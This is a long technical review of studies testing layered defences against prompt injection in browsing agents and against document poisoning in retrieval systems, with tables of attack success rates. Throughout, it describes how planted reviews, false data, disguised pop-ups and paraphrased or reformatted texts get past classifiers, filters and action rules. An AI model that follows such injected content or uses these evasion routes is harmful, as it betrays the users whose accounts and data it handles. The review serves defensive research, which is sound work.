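In the same test, one safety layer seems to have weakened another. Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead. This happened in about 16% of the attempts without auto mode, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. In 20 of the 21, the older model was Opus 4.8. The attempts that triggered the classifiers may have contained unusually strong attacks, so the older model might not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who tested only Fable 5.1's own answers would have missed most of the successful attacks.

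Anthropic's coding tests show more clearly how a model and its safeguards fail together. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each, a harsher test than most real attackers could arrange. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 90.93% of attempts succeeded without probes and 18.21% with them. Against Sonnet 5, the rates were 19.47% and 15.76%. The probes therefore stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 5, but only about one-fifth of those on Sonnet 5.

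Sonnet 5 may have resisted the obvious attacks by itself, so that the attacks that succeeded were mostly ones the probes also missed. Or the probes may work less well with that model. Either way, a developer who assumed the probes would work as well with Sonnet 5 as they did with Opus 5 would have expected a combined rate of about 4%, roughly a quarter of the actual rate.

Repetition had a large effect in this test too. Attacks on Fable 5.1 with probes succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, the lowest rate of any protected model, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

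Fable 5.1 did much better on Gray Swan's broader benchmark than on the coding test. The benchmark covers coding, other tools and computer use, but not browsing. Without any safeguards specific to injection, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. The benchmark's attacks came from public competitions and were not written for Fable 5.1, which may explain much of the difference.

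Anthropic has released two newer models since these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.1's rates do not carry over to either model, since the results for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 show that the same kind of safeguard can help one model much more than another.

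### Shared blind spots and false confidence

Critics of stacking object that detectors often resemble one another. Developers train them on the same published attacks, build them from similar language models and give them the same text to judge. A malicious review that reads like an honest customer's may therefore get past two classifiers and the agent's own training for the same reason. Tests on retrieval systems provide evidence of this overlap. If a company multiplies the three miss rates as though they were independent, its estimate could be 100 times too low, as in the example where the estimated miss rate is 0.1% and the actual rate is 10%.

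An estimate like that could itself do harm. A user who believes an agent is almost immune may connect it to a mailbox or bank account that they would otherwise have kept separate, and a developer may remove a confirmation step that seems unnecessary. The added exposure could then outweigh the benefit of the extra layer.

Reports of very low rates can encourage this confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on that model had failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In the September test, which used different scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The Decoder also reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8%, but by then the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and included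 answers from older models when a misuse classifier had blocked the request. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Supporters of layered defences can reply that deterministic layers do not share the detectors' blind spots. The review, however persuasive, cannot change which banks are on Chrome's list of sensitive sites, and the restriction on web addresses applies whether or not the classifier noticed an attack. An attacker whose wording fools every model in the stack still has to find an action that the fixed rules permit. Parker adds that people can audit the origin sets and reason about what they allow, which is much harder with a classifier.

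This reply is strongest when the attack needs something unusual, such as a visit to the user's bank or a message sent from another site, and weaker when the attack uses only what the task already requires. Suppose the user asks Chrome's agent to buy the earbuds, and the false recall claim leads it to choose a different pair. The fixed rules do not apply, because the shop is already in the origin set and the agent does not need to visit a bank or invent a web address. Spotlighting and the classifier target instructions, and the review may contain none. The critic is unlikely to block the purchase, because the user did ask for earbuds. The remaining defence is the confirmation before payment, when the user has to notice that the basket contains the wrong pair.

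## Tests of single and combined layers in browsing agents

Anthropic's tests compare browsing agents with all their safeguards on and with all of them off. A layer ablation tests the safeguards separately and in combination. It needs four arms, or versions of the agent, for two layers: one with neither layer, two with a single layer each, and one with both. It needs eight for three layers. Three experiments from 2026 cover some of these arms for agents that read the web.

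### MicroNet

Zverev and colleagues built the MicroNet benchmark to compare SPIDES with other defences. Existing benchmarks had few ordinary tasks that move data between sites, so a defence could block every such transfer without lowering its score. MicroNet is a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The team put 16 sites on the user's trusted list, including every site where the user has an account, and labelled the elements on their pages.

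The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to trigger an unauthorised action and half to leak private data. In 29 attacks the attacker posts on a trusted site as one of its users, in 16 the attacker controls a frame within a trusted page, and in 11 the attacker runs the whole site. Fifty attacks give the agent instructions, and the other six plant false data that the user's task depends on.

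A model's training might lead it to ignore a planted instruction, which would make a weak defence look strong. To prevent this, once a planted instruction reaches the model, the test software replaces the model's choice with a fixed series of actions that carries out the attack. The defence can still block those actions. The software does this only for the 50 instruction attacks. For false-data attacks, the model's own choices are used, because it is impossible to predict which decision the data will affect.

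The team tested five models and ran every attack and task five times. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5. Its last two columns are calculated from the published rates for each type of attack and task. UCM stands for Untrusted Content Masking, and UCM+ is a stricter version that Zverev and colleagues made for the comparison.

| Defence | Instruction attacks that succeeded | False-data attacks that succeeded | All attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
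|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| SOPGuard | 77.2% | 40.0% | 73.2% | 90.0% |
| UCM | 0% | 56.7% | 6.1% | 56.1% |
| UCM+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82.1% |

Across the five models, SOPGuard let through 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks. Attacks that stay within one site do not trigger its check. In one scenario, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. With SOPGuard, the attack succeeded in all 25 runs and the user never saw a warning. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from saving the change in all 25 runs. With Claude Opus 5.5, SOPGuard reduced the overall attack success rate only from 57.5% to 53.2%.

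UCM let through 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks, and all the attacks it let through used false data. The overall rate is low because the benchmark contains few such attacks. If half of the attacks had used false data, the overall rate would have been between 22% and 32%. The rates for false-data attacks are also rough, because they come from six scenarios repeated five times.

UCM+ closes this gap by also hiding the quarantined model's answers, which UCM shows to the agent. The agent can still pass an answer on to a form or to the user but cannot base a decision on it. Neither UCM+ nor SPIDES let any attacks through with any of the five models.

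UCM+ had already reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, so the action rules in SPIDES could not lower it further, but they did help the agent complete more tasks. On the 15 tasks where the agent had to read something before choosing an action, Sonnet 5 completed 96.0% with SPIDES and 81.3% with UCM+.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the rules, because SPIDES adds both the ability to inspect hidden text and the rules that make inspection safer, and no arm had only one of these. The team also ran a version of the reverse comparison, leaving the text visible and extending SOPGuard with approval rules strict enough to give the same guarantees as SPIDES. The extended SOPGuard completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model when the user would grant at most eight approvals. Masking therefore also made the agent more useful, because an agent that has not read hostile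 text needs fewer checks.

UCM completed 56.1% of tasks, which looks worse than the results from Nikolić and colleagues, whose masked agents did about as well as undefended ones. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Many MicroNet tasks need free text, which UCM's quarantined model cannot return, and this version did not let the user approve a text answer as a fallback.

The zeros depend on two assumptions. The first is that the labels are correct, which was easier to ensure on sites the researchers had built than it would be on a live shop that changes every week. The second is that the user refuses any request the attacker has influenced, as the simulated user did whenever SPIDES asked for approval during an attack. For false-data attacks, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged whether the attacker had influenced the request. The zero for SPIDES therefore means that no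 attack succeeded without a request for approval, and a real user might have granted some of those requests. UCM+ never asks the user for anything, so its zero depends on the labels but not on the user.

MicroNet has no classifier or other filter that screens text by its content. It can compare page labels with action rules, but it provides no evidence on whether adding a filter to either would help.

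### The Cognitive Firewall

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, tested a defence with two filters and an action guard. The first filter runs in the user's browser and looks for text that the page's styling hides from people. The second sends the remaining text to a language model (Llama 3 8B in the prototype), which looks for signs of manipulation and then drafts a plan. The guard compares each web request in that plan with a list of permitted sites. If the user's task only requires reading, the guard also blocks requests that would change or delete something.

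The test set had 1,000 samples, of which 677 were attacks. Each attack went through the checks in order until one stopped it. The table gives the published counts and the miss rates calculated from them.

| Layer | Attacks that reached it | Attacks it stopped | Attacks it missed | Miss rate, given the earlier misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-text check | 677 | 89 | 588 | 86.9% |
| Model-based check | 588 | 323 | 265 | 45.1% |
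| Action guard | 265 | 259 | 6 | 2.3% |

These are the conditional miss rates in the formula for three layers. Multiplied together, they give

588/677 × 265/588 × 6/265 = 6/677,

or about 0.9%. Lan and Kaul also report the rates after one and two layers, 86.9% and 39.2%, as an ablation.

Lan and Kaul never ran the guard alone, so their published counts don't establish how much the combination improved on its best layer. The guard faced only the 265 attacks that both filters had missed. If it had missed 2.3% of all 677 attacks, it would have let through about 16 on its own, and adding both filters would have stopped only ten of those. It might instead have missed all 412 attacks that the filters stopped, in which case it would have let through 418, or 62%, and the filters would have been essential. The counts are consistent with both possibilities. The two filters were inadequate without the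 guard, however, since 265 attacks passed both.

Another weakness is that Lan and Kaul assume an undefended attack success rate of 100% and did not measure it by running an agent without defences. Agents ignore many injections even without defences. For example, more than 70% of attacks failed against the undefended agent with every model that Zhao and colleagues tested. The Cognitive Firewall's figures therefore measure how many attacks it intercepted, which may be far more than would have caused harm.

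The attacks also suit the design because Lan and Kaul sorted them into categories that match the three layers: hidden text for the first check, manipulative language for the second, and harmful requests for the guard. This makes the layers look complementary, since each category has a layer designed to stop it. An attacker has no reason to write attacks in these proportions. If an attacker used a visible, polite review to request an action that the user's task permits, the attack would fall outside all three categories.

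The hidden-text check stopped 89 attacks in total, but the set contained about 240 hidden-text attacks, so it missed at least 60% of them. The model-based check and the guard therefore had to stop most of the hidden-text attacks in this test. One likely reason for the misses is that the prototype mainly measures opacity and font size, while some of the attacks hid text behind other parts of the page. Better measurements might fix this, since the browser has the information the check needs.

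Lan and Kaul then tried 300 attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, 100 using each of three techniques. The hidden-text check stopped none of them. The model-based check stopped 223 and the guard stopped 75, so two attacks (0.67%) succeeded.

Both successful attacks used ordinary business language to disguise a harmful request. Of the 100 attacks of this kind, the model-based check stopped only 39 and the guard stopped another 59. In the remaining two, the wording led the model-based stage to judge that the user's task allowed changes as well as reading. The guard relies on that judgement, so the same mistake made it apply the looser rule and let the action through. An attacker can therefore influence which of the guard's rules applies, even though the rules themselves are deterministic.

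The adaptive attacks succeeded 0.67% of the time, slightly less than the 0.88% on the original set, although an attacker who knows the defence should do better. The difference could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect how little the attackers adapted, because Lan and Kaul describe three techniques chosen in advance and no search that repeatedly revised failed attacks. This test was therefore milder than the one in which Nasr and colleagues broke most of 12 defences.

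### LivePI

LivePI, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, puts attacks into real email, chat, web and file services that the researchers control. The agent, OpenClaw, can run commands, read files and send money from a small cryptocurrency wallet, as well as browse the web. The tested defence combines a detector that checks incoming text against fixed patterns with the gate on tool calls. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model, the defence cut the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero across 169 cases.

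The 27.2% rate was measured, unlike the Cognitive Firewall's starting point. It represents 46 successful attacks, and the sources of those attacks limit how far the result applies to browsing.

| Where the attacker placed the text | Attacks | Successes with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 10 |
| Documents on the computer | 50 | 17 |
| Code repositories | 4 | 4 |
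| Web pages | 50 | 0 |

All 50 web page attacks failed against GPT-5.3-Codex even without the defence, so the defence had nothing to improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 10 of the 50, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the defence with that model, only with GPT-5.3-Codex. All the pages were public tutorials on installing a programming language, which are very different from a shopping site with customer reviews and a saved payment card.

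In the group chats, OpenClaw passed strangers' messages to the model in the same role as the user's messages, although it marked web pages and files as tool output. All five models followed every attack in these chats. Giving strangers' messages a different role from the user's might have prevented some of these attacks without either of the two layers, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that change.

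Neither layer was tested alone, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the fall to zero. The gate may have caused nearly all of it, since most of the attackers' goals involved a resource that its seven custom rules covered. The layers' effects are also hard to separate in principle, because the gate uses the detector's warnings when it decides, so switching the detector off would change the gate's decisions too.

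The result counts an attack as stopped if the gate sent the action to a person for review. The custom rule for email normally sends actions for review instead of blocking them, so some of the zeros may depend on the user refusing, as the zeros in MicroNet do. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of the 46 attacks the gate blocked and how many it sent for review. Although none of these 46 previously successful attacks succeeded, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

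### Other tests on web agents

No published experiment on browsing agents appears to test all eight on/off combinations of page labels, a content filter and action rules. MicroNet has labels and rules but no filter, and the Cognitive Firewall and LivePI have filters and rules but no labels. Several other studies make part of this comparison.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defences one at a time. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like routine notices, such as a request to sign in again, and had no openly harmful visible text. The button led to a page or download that the attacker controlled. The team used copies of ten real sites and an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. They first tested fixed pop-ups, then had a language model revise each one for up to ten rounds using feedback from the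 defence.

The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal. The agent reads both a screenshot and a list of page elements.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B, a classifier that reads the page | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a classifier that reads the screenshot | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, a model that checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% |
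| Warning in the prompt, taken from WASP | 93.7% | 97.4% |

SnapGuard appears to be by far the best defence against the fixed attacks, but most of its alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders around the test pages triggered this measure. Its protection largely disappeared once the attacker could change the background. DeAction was weaker against the fixed attacks but lost less of its protection under adaptive attack. It did best when the attacker wanted the agent to grant a permission, which is easier to recognise as unrelated to the user's task.

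Multiplying 80.6% by 74.1% would not give a valid estimate of how SnapGuard and DeAction would do together, because the attacker prepared separate pop-ups for each defence and nobody tested one pop-up against both. Against the combination, the attacker would have to satisfy both checks at once, which might be much harder or only slightly harder. The study also had no fixed rule on where a click could lead. A gate such as ceLLMate's would check the destination, the one part of these attacks that the attacker cannot make look innocent.

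*Harness Matters* (2026) measures something close to conditional miss rates inside existing web agents. It divides an agent's work into reading the page, planning, and carrying out the action, and reports how often each stage stops an attack. In Browser Use, a widely used open-source agent, reading the page stopped 18.9% of attacks and planning stopped 44.3%. In Agent-E, reading the page stopped 79.0% and planning stopped 10.7%. The last stage stopped no attacks in either agent.

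These stages are ordinary parts of the agents, not added defences, so the zeros are not evidence against action rules. They show that the last stage offers no protection unless a developer adds some. Agent-E's planning stage may look weak because the page-reading stage had already stopped the attacks that planning would have caught, or because its planner is worse at resisting attacks. The rates alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

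A defence can also get credit for attacks that the agent would have ignored. *Prismata* (2026), which describes a system for confining injections that cross between sites, reports two measures for this reason. Across its attack tests, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%. The system removed or downgraded the hostile content in 93.1% of attacks, so a small part of the final result came from the agent ignoring content the system had missed. The tests by Lan and Kaul would have been more informative if they had made the same distinction.

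*Silent Egress* (2026) comes closer to a full ablation for a single kind of harm, an agent that leaks data after reading a web page. Each arm had 30 runs. The agent leaked data in every run without a defence, and in 57% of runs with a warning in the prompt and tags around the untrusted text. A keyword filter on outgoing data prevented all the leaks by itself, so the test could not show whether combining layers would help against a harder attack. Blocking every leak is also easier in a small test with a known secret than when an agent can paraphrase private details.

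### Sixty-six combinations on agents with tools

The largest ablation covers agents that call tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging, but do not operate a browser. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 65 stacks of one to four defences, drawn from 13 published ones, plus an agent with no defences. Each setup had 40 ordinary runs and 240 runs under attack, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the defences used page labels, but they included text filters, spotlighting, limits on which tools the agent could use, and checks on each proposed action.

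The results support combining layers that work at different points. Pairs that combined a text defence with a control on tools or actions had an average ASR of 1.7%, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences and 13.3% for the undefended agent. The difference fits the argument that two defences reading the same text tend to miss the same attacks. It could also mean that the control on tools accounted for most of the reduction in ASR, since the weaker pairs lacked it.

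One pair of defences gives clearer evidence that combining them helps. It puts delimiters around outside text and uses a filter to limit the agent to the tools its task needs. Under attack, the agent completed 75.0% of the user's tasks with both defences, compared with 48.3% with delimiters alone and 52.9% with the tool filter alone. The attack success rate with both was 0.4%.

Adding more layers lowered the ASR further but made the agent nearly useless. With a stack of spotlighting, two text cleaners and an action checker, the ASR was zero, and the agent completed only two of the 40 ordinary tasks (5%), compared with 77.5% for the pair. During the attacks, it never called a tool that could change anything, so it had little chance to do harm. Ranking by ASR alone would place this stack above the pair.

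The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with one another, which can happen even when each defence works well alone. In a related test of spotlighting and one of the cleaners, spotlighting added its marker to a file's identification number, so the agent could not find the file. When the researchers changed the four-part stack to record where cleaned text came from, task completion rose from 5% to 35% and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

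Chen and colleagues also wrote attacks against three complete stacks, tailoring them to each stack's defences and the order of those defences. They ran 100 attacks per stack, then repeated the same attacks on an undefended agent.

| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
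| Action checker and one text cleaner | 50.0% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| Spotlighting, two text cleaners and action checker | 5.0% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

All three stacks stopped some attacks that worked on the undefended agent, so layering still helped against an attacker who knew the layers. The stack of four defences did no better than the stack of two, the delimiters and tool filter. The comparison is approximate because each stack faced attacks written for it, and differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

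In a smaller test, a language model made up to five attempts per task to get past each stack. It succeeded on one of ten tasks against the four-part stack, one of ten against the delimiters and tool filter, and one of eight against the action checker and cleaner. Many of the attacks it found looked like ordinary data the task required, such as a changed billing detail.

Fixed benchmarks often cannot detect a benefit from combining layers because one layer alone already reduces the attack success rate to zero. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one filter on what an agent sends to its tools and another on what the tools return. The filter on returned text reduced the attack success rate to zero by itself. Adding the other filter left the rate at zero and slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, though it might have helped against a stronger attacker.

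## When layers fail together: tests on retrieval systems

A system that answers questions from retrieved documents is easier to test than a browsing agent, because each run ends in one answer that software can check. Researchers have therefore published more layer ablations for retrieval systems. These systems take no actions, so their layers only screen documents or check answers. The results range from a stack in which every layer helped to one that gave no protection once the attacker adapted.

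### A stack in which every layer helped

Ramakrishnan and Balaji report the most favourable result in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). They wrote 847 attacks that plant instructions in retrieved text and ran them against seven models, all from 2023. The first of their three layers filters out passages that resemble known attacks. The second changes the prompt, spotlighting each document and warning the model that the document may contain hostile instructions. The third checks the finished response for signs that an attack worked.

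They added the layers one at a time. The third column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of previously successful attacks that each new layer stopped.

| Layers | ASR | Stopped by the new layer | Performance on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | – | 100% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 44% | 97.1% |
| Filter and prompt changes | 23.4% | 43% | 95.8% |
| Filter, prompt changes and response check | 8.7% | 63% | 94.3% |

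The layers also differed in which attacks they stopped. The filter cut the success rate by 78% for crude attacks but by only 42% for the most sophisticated ones. The prompt changes cut it by 62% to 67% across the levels of difficulty. The response check stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed both earlier layers, and most of the attacks that got past all three were sophisticated.

The published success rates cover only one order of adding layers, so we can't tell from them how well the prompt changes or the response check would work alone. The 62% to 67% cuts are larger than the 43% cut in the table, and if the larger cuts are for the prompt changes alone, the filter had already caught some of the attacks that the prompt changes would have stopped. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, and Ramakrishnan and Balaji left adaptive attackers to later work.

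### One layer doing most of the work

Other ablations give nearly all the credit to one layer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combined two layers against false documents. The first trains the retriever to rank falsified versions of a document below the original. The second generates one answer from all five retrieved passages, then five more answers, each with a different passage left out. It scores each passage i by

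A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ × max(0, ΔH_i)

where s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, ΔH_i is how far the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone, and λ sets the weight of that fall. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers again.

The table gives the results on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

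| Layers | ASR | Questions with the right passage among the five retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Trained retriever | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| Removal check | 0% | 25.9% |
| Both | 0% | 31.4% |

The removal check alone brought the attack success rate (ASR) to zero, so the trained retriever could not lower it further. The retriever helped by finding the right passage more often. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it had a higher ASR than the ordinary retriever (9.1% against 6.1%), though each test had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack.

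The zero was also easier to reach than it looks, because nine in ten attacks failed with no defence and no question had more than one planted passage among those retrieved. If two planted passages support the same false answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that removing one passage cannot deal with such coordinated attacks, and they have not tested the system against them. The removal check might fail against the five texts per question that Zou and colleagues planted, and the trained retriever might matter more in that case.

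*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also reports one active layer, but it did not help. The system classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack by looking up similar past records. The attacker plants records of real attacks relabelled as harmless. Three layers push suspicious records down the ranking. One checks how closely a record matches the query, another checks whether its label fits the traffic it resembles, and the third checks whether it contains injected instructions.

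At a poisoning rate of 30%, the system's F1 score was 0.170 with no defence. The matching check alone left it unchanged, the instruction check alone raised it to 0.174, and the label check alone lowered it to 0.153. With all three layers, the score was 0.155. The label check therefore determined how the three layers performed together, but it made the system slightly worse. One likely reason is that it pushed useful records down the ranking along with planted ones.

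Apurba and colleagues nevertheless call the label check the main contributor to robustness. They compare the defended system under attack with the undefended system under no attack. At the highest poisoning rate, the defended system kept 57% of that baseline score, but the undefended system kept about 62%. An ablation needs to include the undefended system under the same attack, or a developer can mistake a layer that changes the result for one that improves it. Even with no attack, the system's F1 was only 0.27, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary classifier on the same traffic.

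The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) provides a more complete test. It covers all eight combinations of three layers, with hypotheses set out before any attacks were run. The system tested answers questions about British building rules from passages of text and from a graph, a network of linked facts that software extracts from the documents.

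The first layer admits passages only from a list of registered documents. The second corrects links in the graph that contradict official values. The third withholds an answer if a checking model cannot confirm it from the cited passages. Each figure covers 72 poisoned questions, asked three times.

| Layers | ASR | Refused | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Document list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
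| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Document list and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Document list and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The document list provided nearly all the useful protection. Adding the answer check stopped the last five successful attacks out of 216 runs, but correct answers fell from 85.6% to 19.4% because the system refused most questions. The graph check had no measurable effect in any combination.

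Those last five attacks succeeded even though the answers cited no planted passages. In two similar cases from a later run, He found the false claim in the graph's descriptions of people, things and rules. The software had written these descriptions from the planted documents without recording their source. The document list covers passages, the graph check covers links, and the answer check covers cited evidence, so none of them covers the descriptions. Layers can therefore miss the same attack because of how a system is built, however the attack is worded.

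The thesis also tests three attacks designed to evade particular layers. None did better than the ordinary attack, because the document list excludes unregistered documents whatever their wording. A browsing agent that compares unfamiliar shops has no such list.

### TRIS: a third layer that can hurt or help

Whether another layer is worth adding can depend on the attack. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) also tested all eight combinations of three layers that sit between the retriever and the model. The retriever selects 50 passages, which may include any of the attacker's five planted texts.

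The first layer uses a second language model to sort the passages into three clusters by similarity and keeps the largest cluster. The second layer compares the opening words of each passage with the question, because the published poisoning attack leaves a recognisable overlap there. The third layer has a model answer the question from memory and drops any passage that strongly contradicts that answer, but keeps the passage if the model is unsure.

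The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions. In the optimised attack, the attacker uses the retriever's internal workings to make the planted text rank highly.

| Layers | Standard attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Wording check | 4% | about 71% |
| Memory check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and wording check | 3% | 53% |
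| Clustering and memory check | 11% | 27.8% |
| Wording check and memory check | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% |

The wording check provided almost all of the protection against the standard attack. Adding clustering lowered the ASR from 4% to 3%, a difference of one question in 100.

Adding the memory check to those two layers raised the ASR from 3% to 9%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the rise to the memory check discarding good passages because their phrasing differed from the model's own answer. Discarding good passages gives the planted ones a larger share of the model's input. With only 100 questions, the six-point rise could be due to chance. But on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, the ASR rose from 12% with two layers to 31% with three, which is unlikely to be chance.

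The optimised attack reverses the order. The wording check and the memory check were each nearly useless against it on their own, but the memory check and clustering together reduced the attack success rate to 27.8%. If the two had worked independently, their separate results would predict a rate of about 55%.

One likely explanation is that this kind of attack needs several planted passages to survive. In a separate test with the standard attack and no defence, one planted passage never produced the attacker's answer, while two did so for 47% of questions and five for 66%. A layer that removes two of the five may therefore leave the attacker's answer in place, while two layers together may remove enough passages to restore the correct one. Calculations based on miss rates assume that a layer either catches or misses each attack, so they can underestimate layers that each remove part of an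 attack.

The team also tested an attacker who knew the design and paraphrased the planted text. The retriever still selected 4.97 of the five texts on average, and the wording check removed almost none of them. On Natural Questions, the paraphrased attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence, 32% with the first two layers and 15% with all three. The memory check raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, it reduced the average number of planted texts that reached the model from 2.55 to 1.22. The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about a third of a second for a system using only the first two layers.

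A developer who tested only the standard attack would have left out the memory check and had twice the attack success rate when attacks were paraphrased. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest running the check only when the first two layers disagree, or on every question if paraphrased attacks are likely.

The memory check also depends on the model already knowing the answer. The check returned no verdict on any of ten questions about events after the model's training, though the first two layers still removed the planted texts. It would not help with the claim that the manufacturer recalled the earbuds last month.

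Each of the main results comes from 100 questions, and some comparisons use only 30. The answering model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, so a current model might have a more accurate memory check or resist more of the false passages. The team did not test attackers who knew which model did the clustering, or attackers who wrote falsehoods consistent with the answering model's internal knowledge.

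The system also needs a large set of passages. When the retriever supplied five instead of 50, the ASR with the defence in place was 85% or more. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to clustering, which is unreliable with so few passages. A fallback rule may also have contributed. If the layers reject every passage, the system gives the model the whole unfiltered set, and five planted texts can fill all five places.

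### TriShieldRAG: three layers judging the same documents

In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Mohanty, Patel and colleagues built a three-layer system based on the usual argument for stacking defences. The first layer scores each document for repetitive wording and for patterns typical of known attacks. The second ranks the retrieved documents by trust and drops the least trusted. The third gives the remaining documents to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) and accepts an answer if at least two agree.

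The researchers used the planted texts that Zou and colleagues had published, five for each of 100 questions, and the system retrieved five documents per question. The researchers then tested an attacker who had read the first layer's rules but had no access to the retriever. This attacker changed only the formatting of the documents.

| Questions | Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, all three layers |
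|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

Against the fixed attack on Natural Questions, the first layer blocked planted documents for 99 of the 100 questions, which left almost nothing for the other two layers to block. Its success depended on a single surface feature of the published attack, which gave every planted document a score of exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the layer blocks. Without that feature, all 500 documents passed. Another check in the same layer, for documents unlike the rest of the collection, did not work in these tests, so a completed version of the layer might do better.

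Without a defence, the change of format lowered the ASR from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions but barely lowered it on HotpotQA. The defended system did worse than the undefended one on Natural Questions and about the same on HotpotQA, so the three layers gave no protection on either dataset.

The later layers failed because both judged the retrieved documents as a group, and the attacker had written much of the group. The second layer calculates trust as

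trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

where consistency is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents. Planted documents all argue for the same false answer, so they share more words with one another than honest documents do. Mohanty and colleagues had expected planted documents to gain the higher consistency scores only when they made up more than half of the group. When they measured the turning point, it was 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on a third set, MS MARCO. On the first of these, one planted document in five is already close to it.

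The test was easier for the second layer because the researchers had tagged the planted documents as coming from a distrusted source, which lowered their trust scores. An attacker posting under an ordinary source name would not have those lower scores, and identifying attackers' documents is the problem the defence is supposed to solve.

The third layer has the same weakness. For the next test, the team set how many of the five documents came from the attacker and ran Natural Questions again. Agreement is the average share of the panel's votes that went to the winning answer.

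| Planted documents out of five | ASR | Agreement among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most when every document was false, and in that case they were wrong 99% of the time. Agreement therefore measured how consistent the documents were, not whether they were true. The companies had trained the models separately, but this did not help when all three read the same false evidence. On several questions, the two smaller models outvoted Claude when it gave the right answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted.

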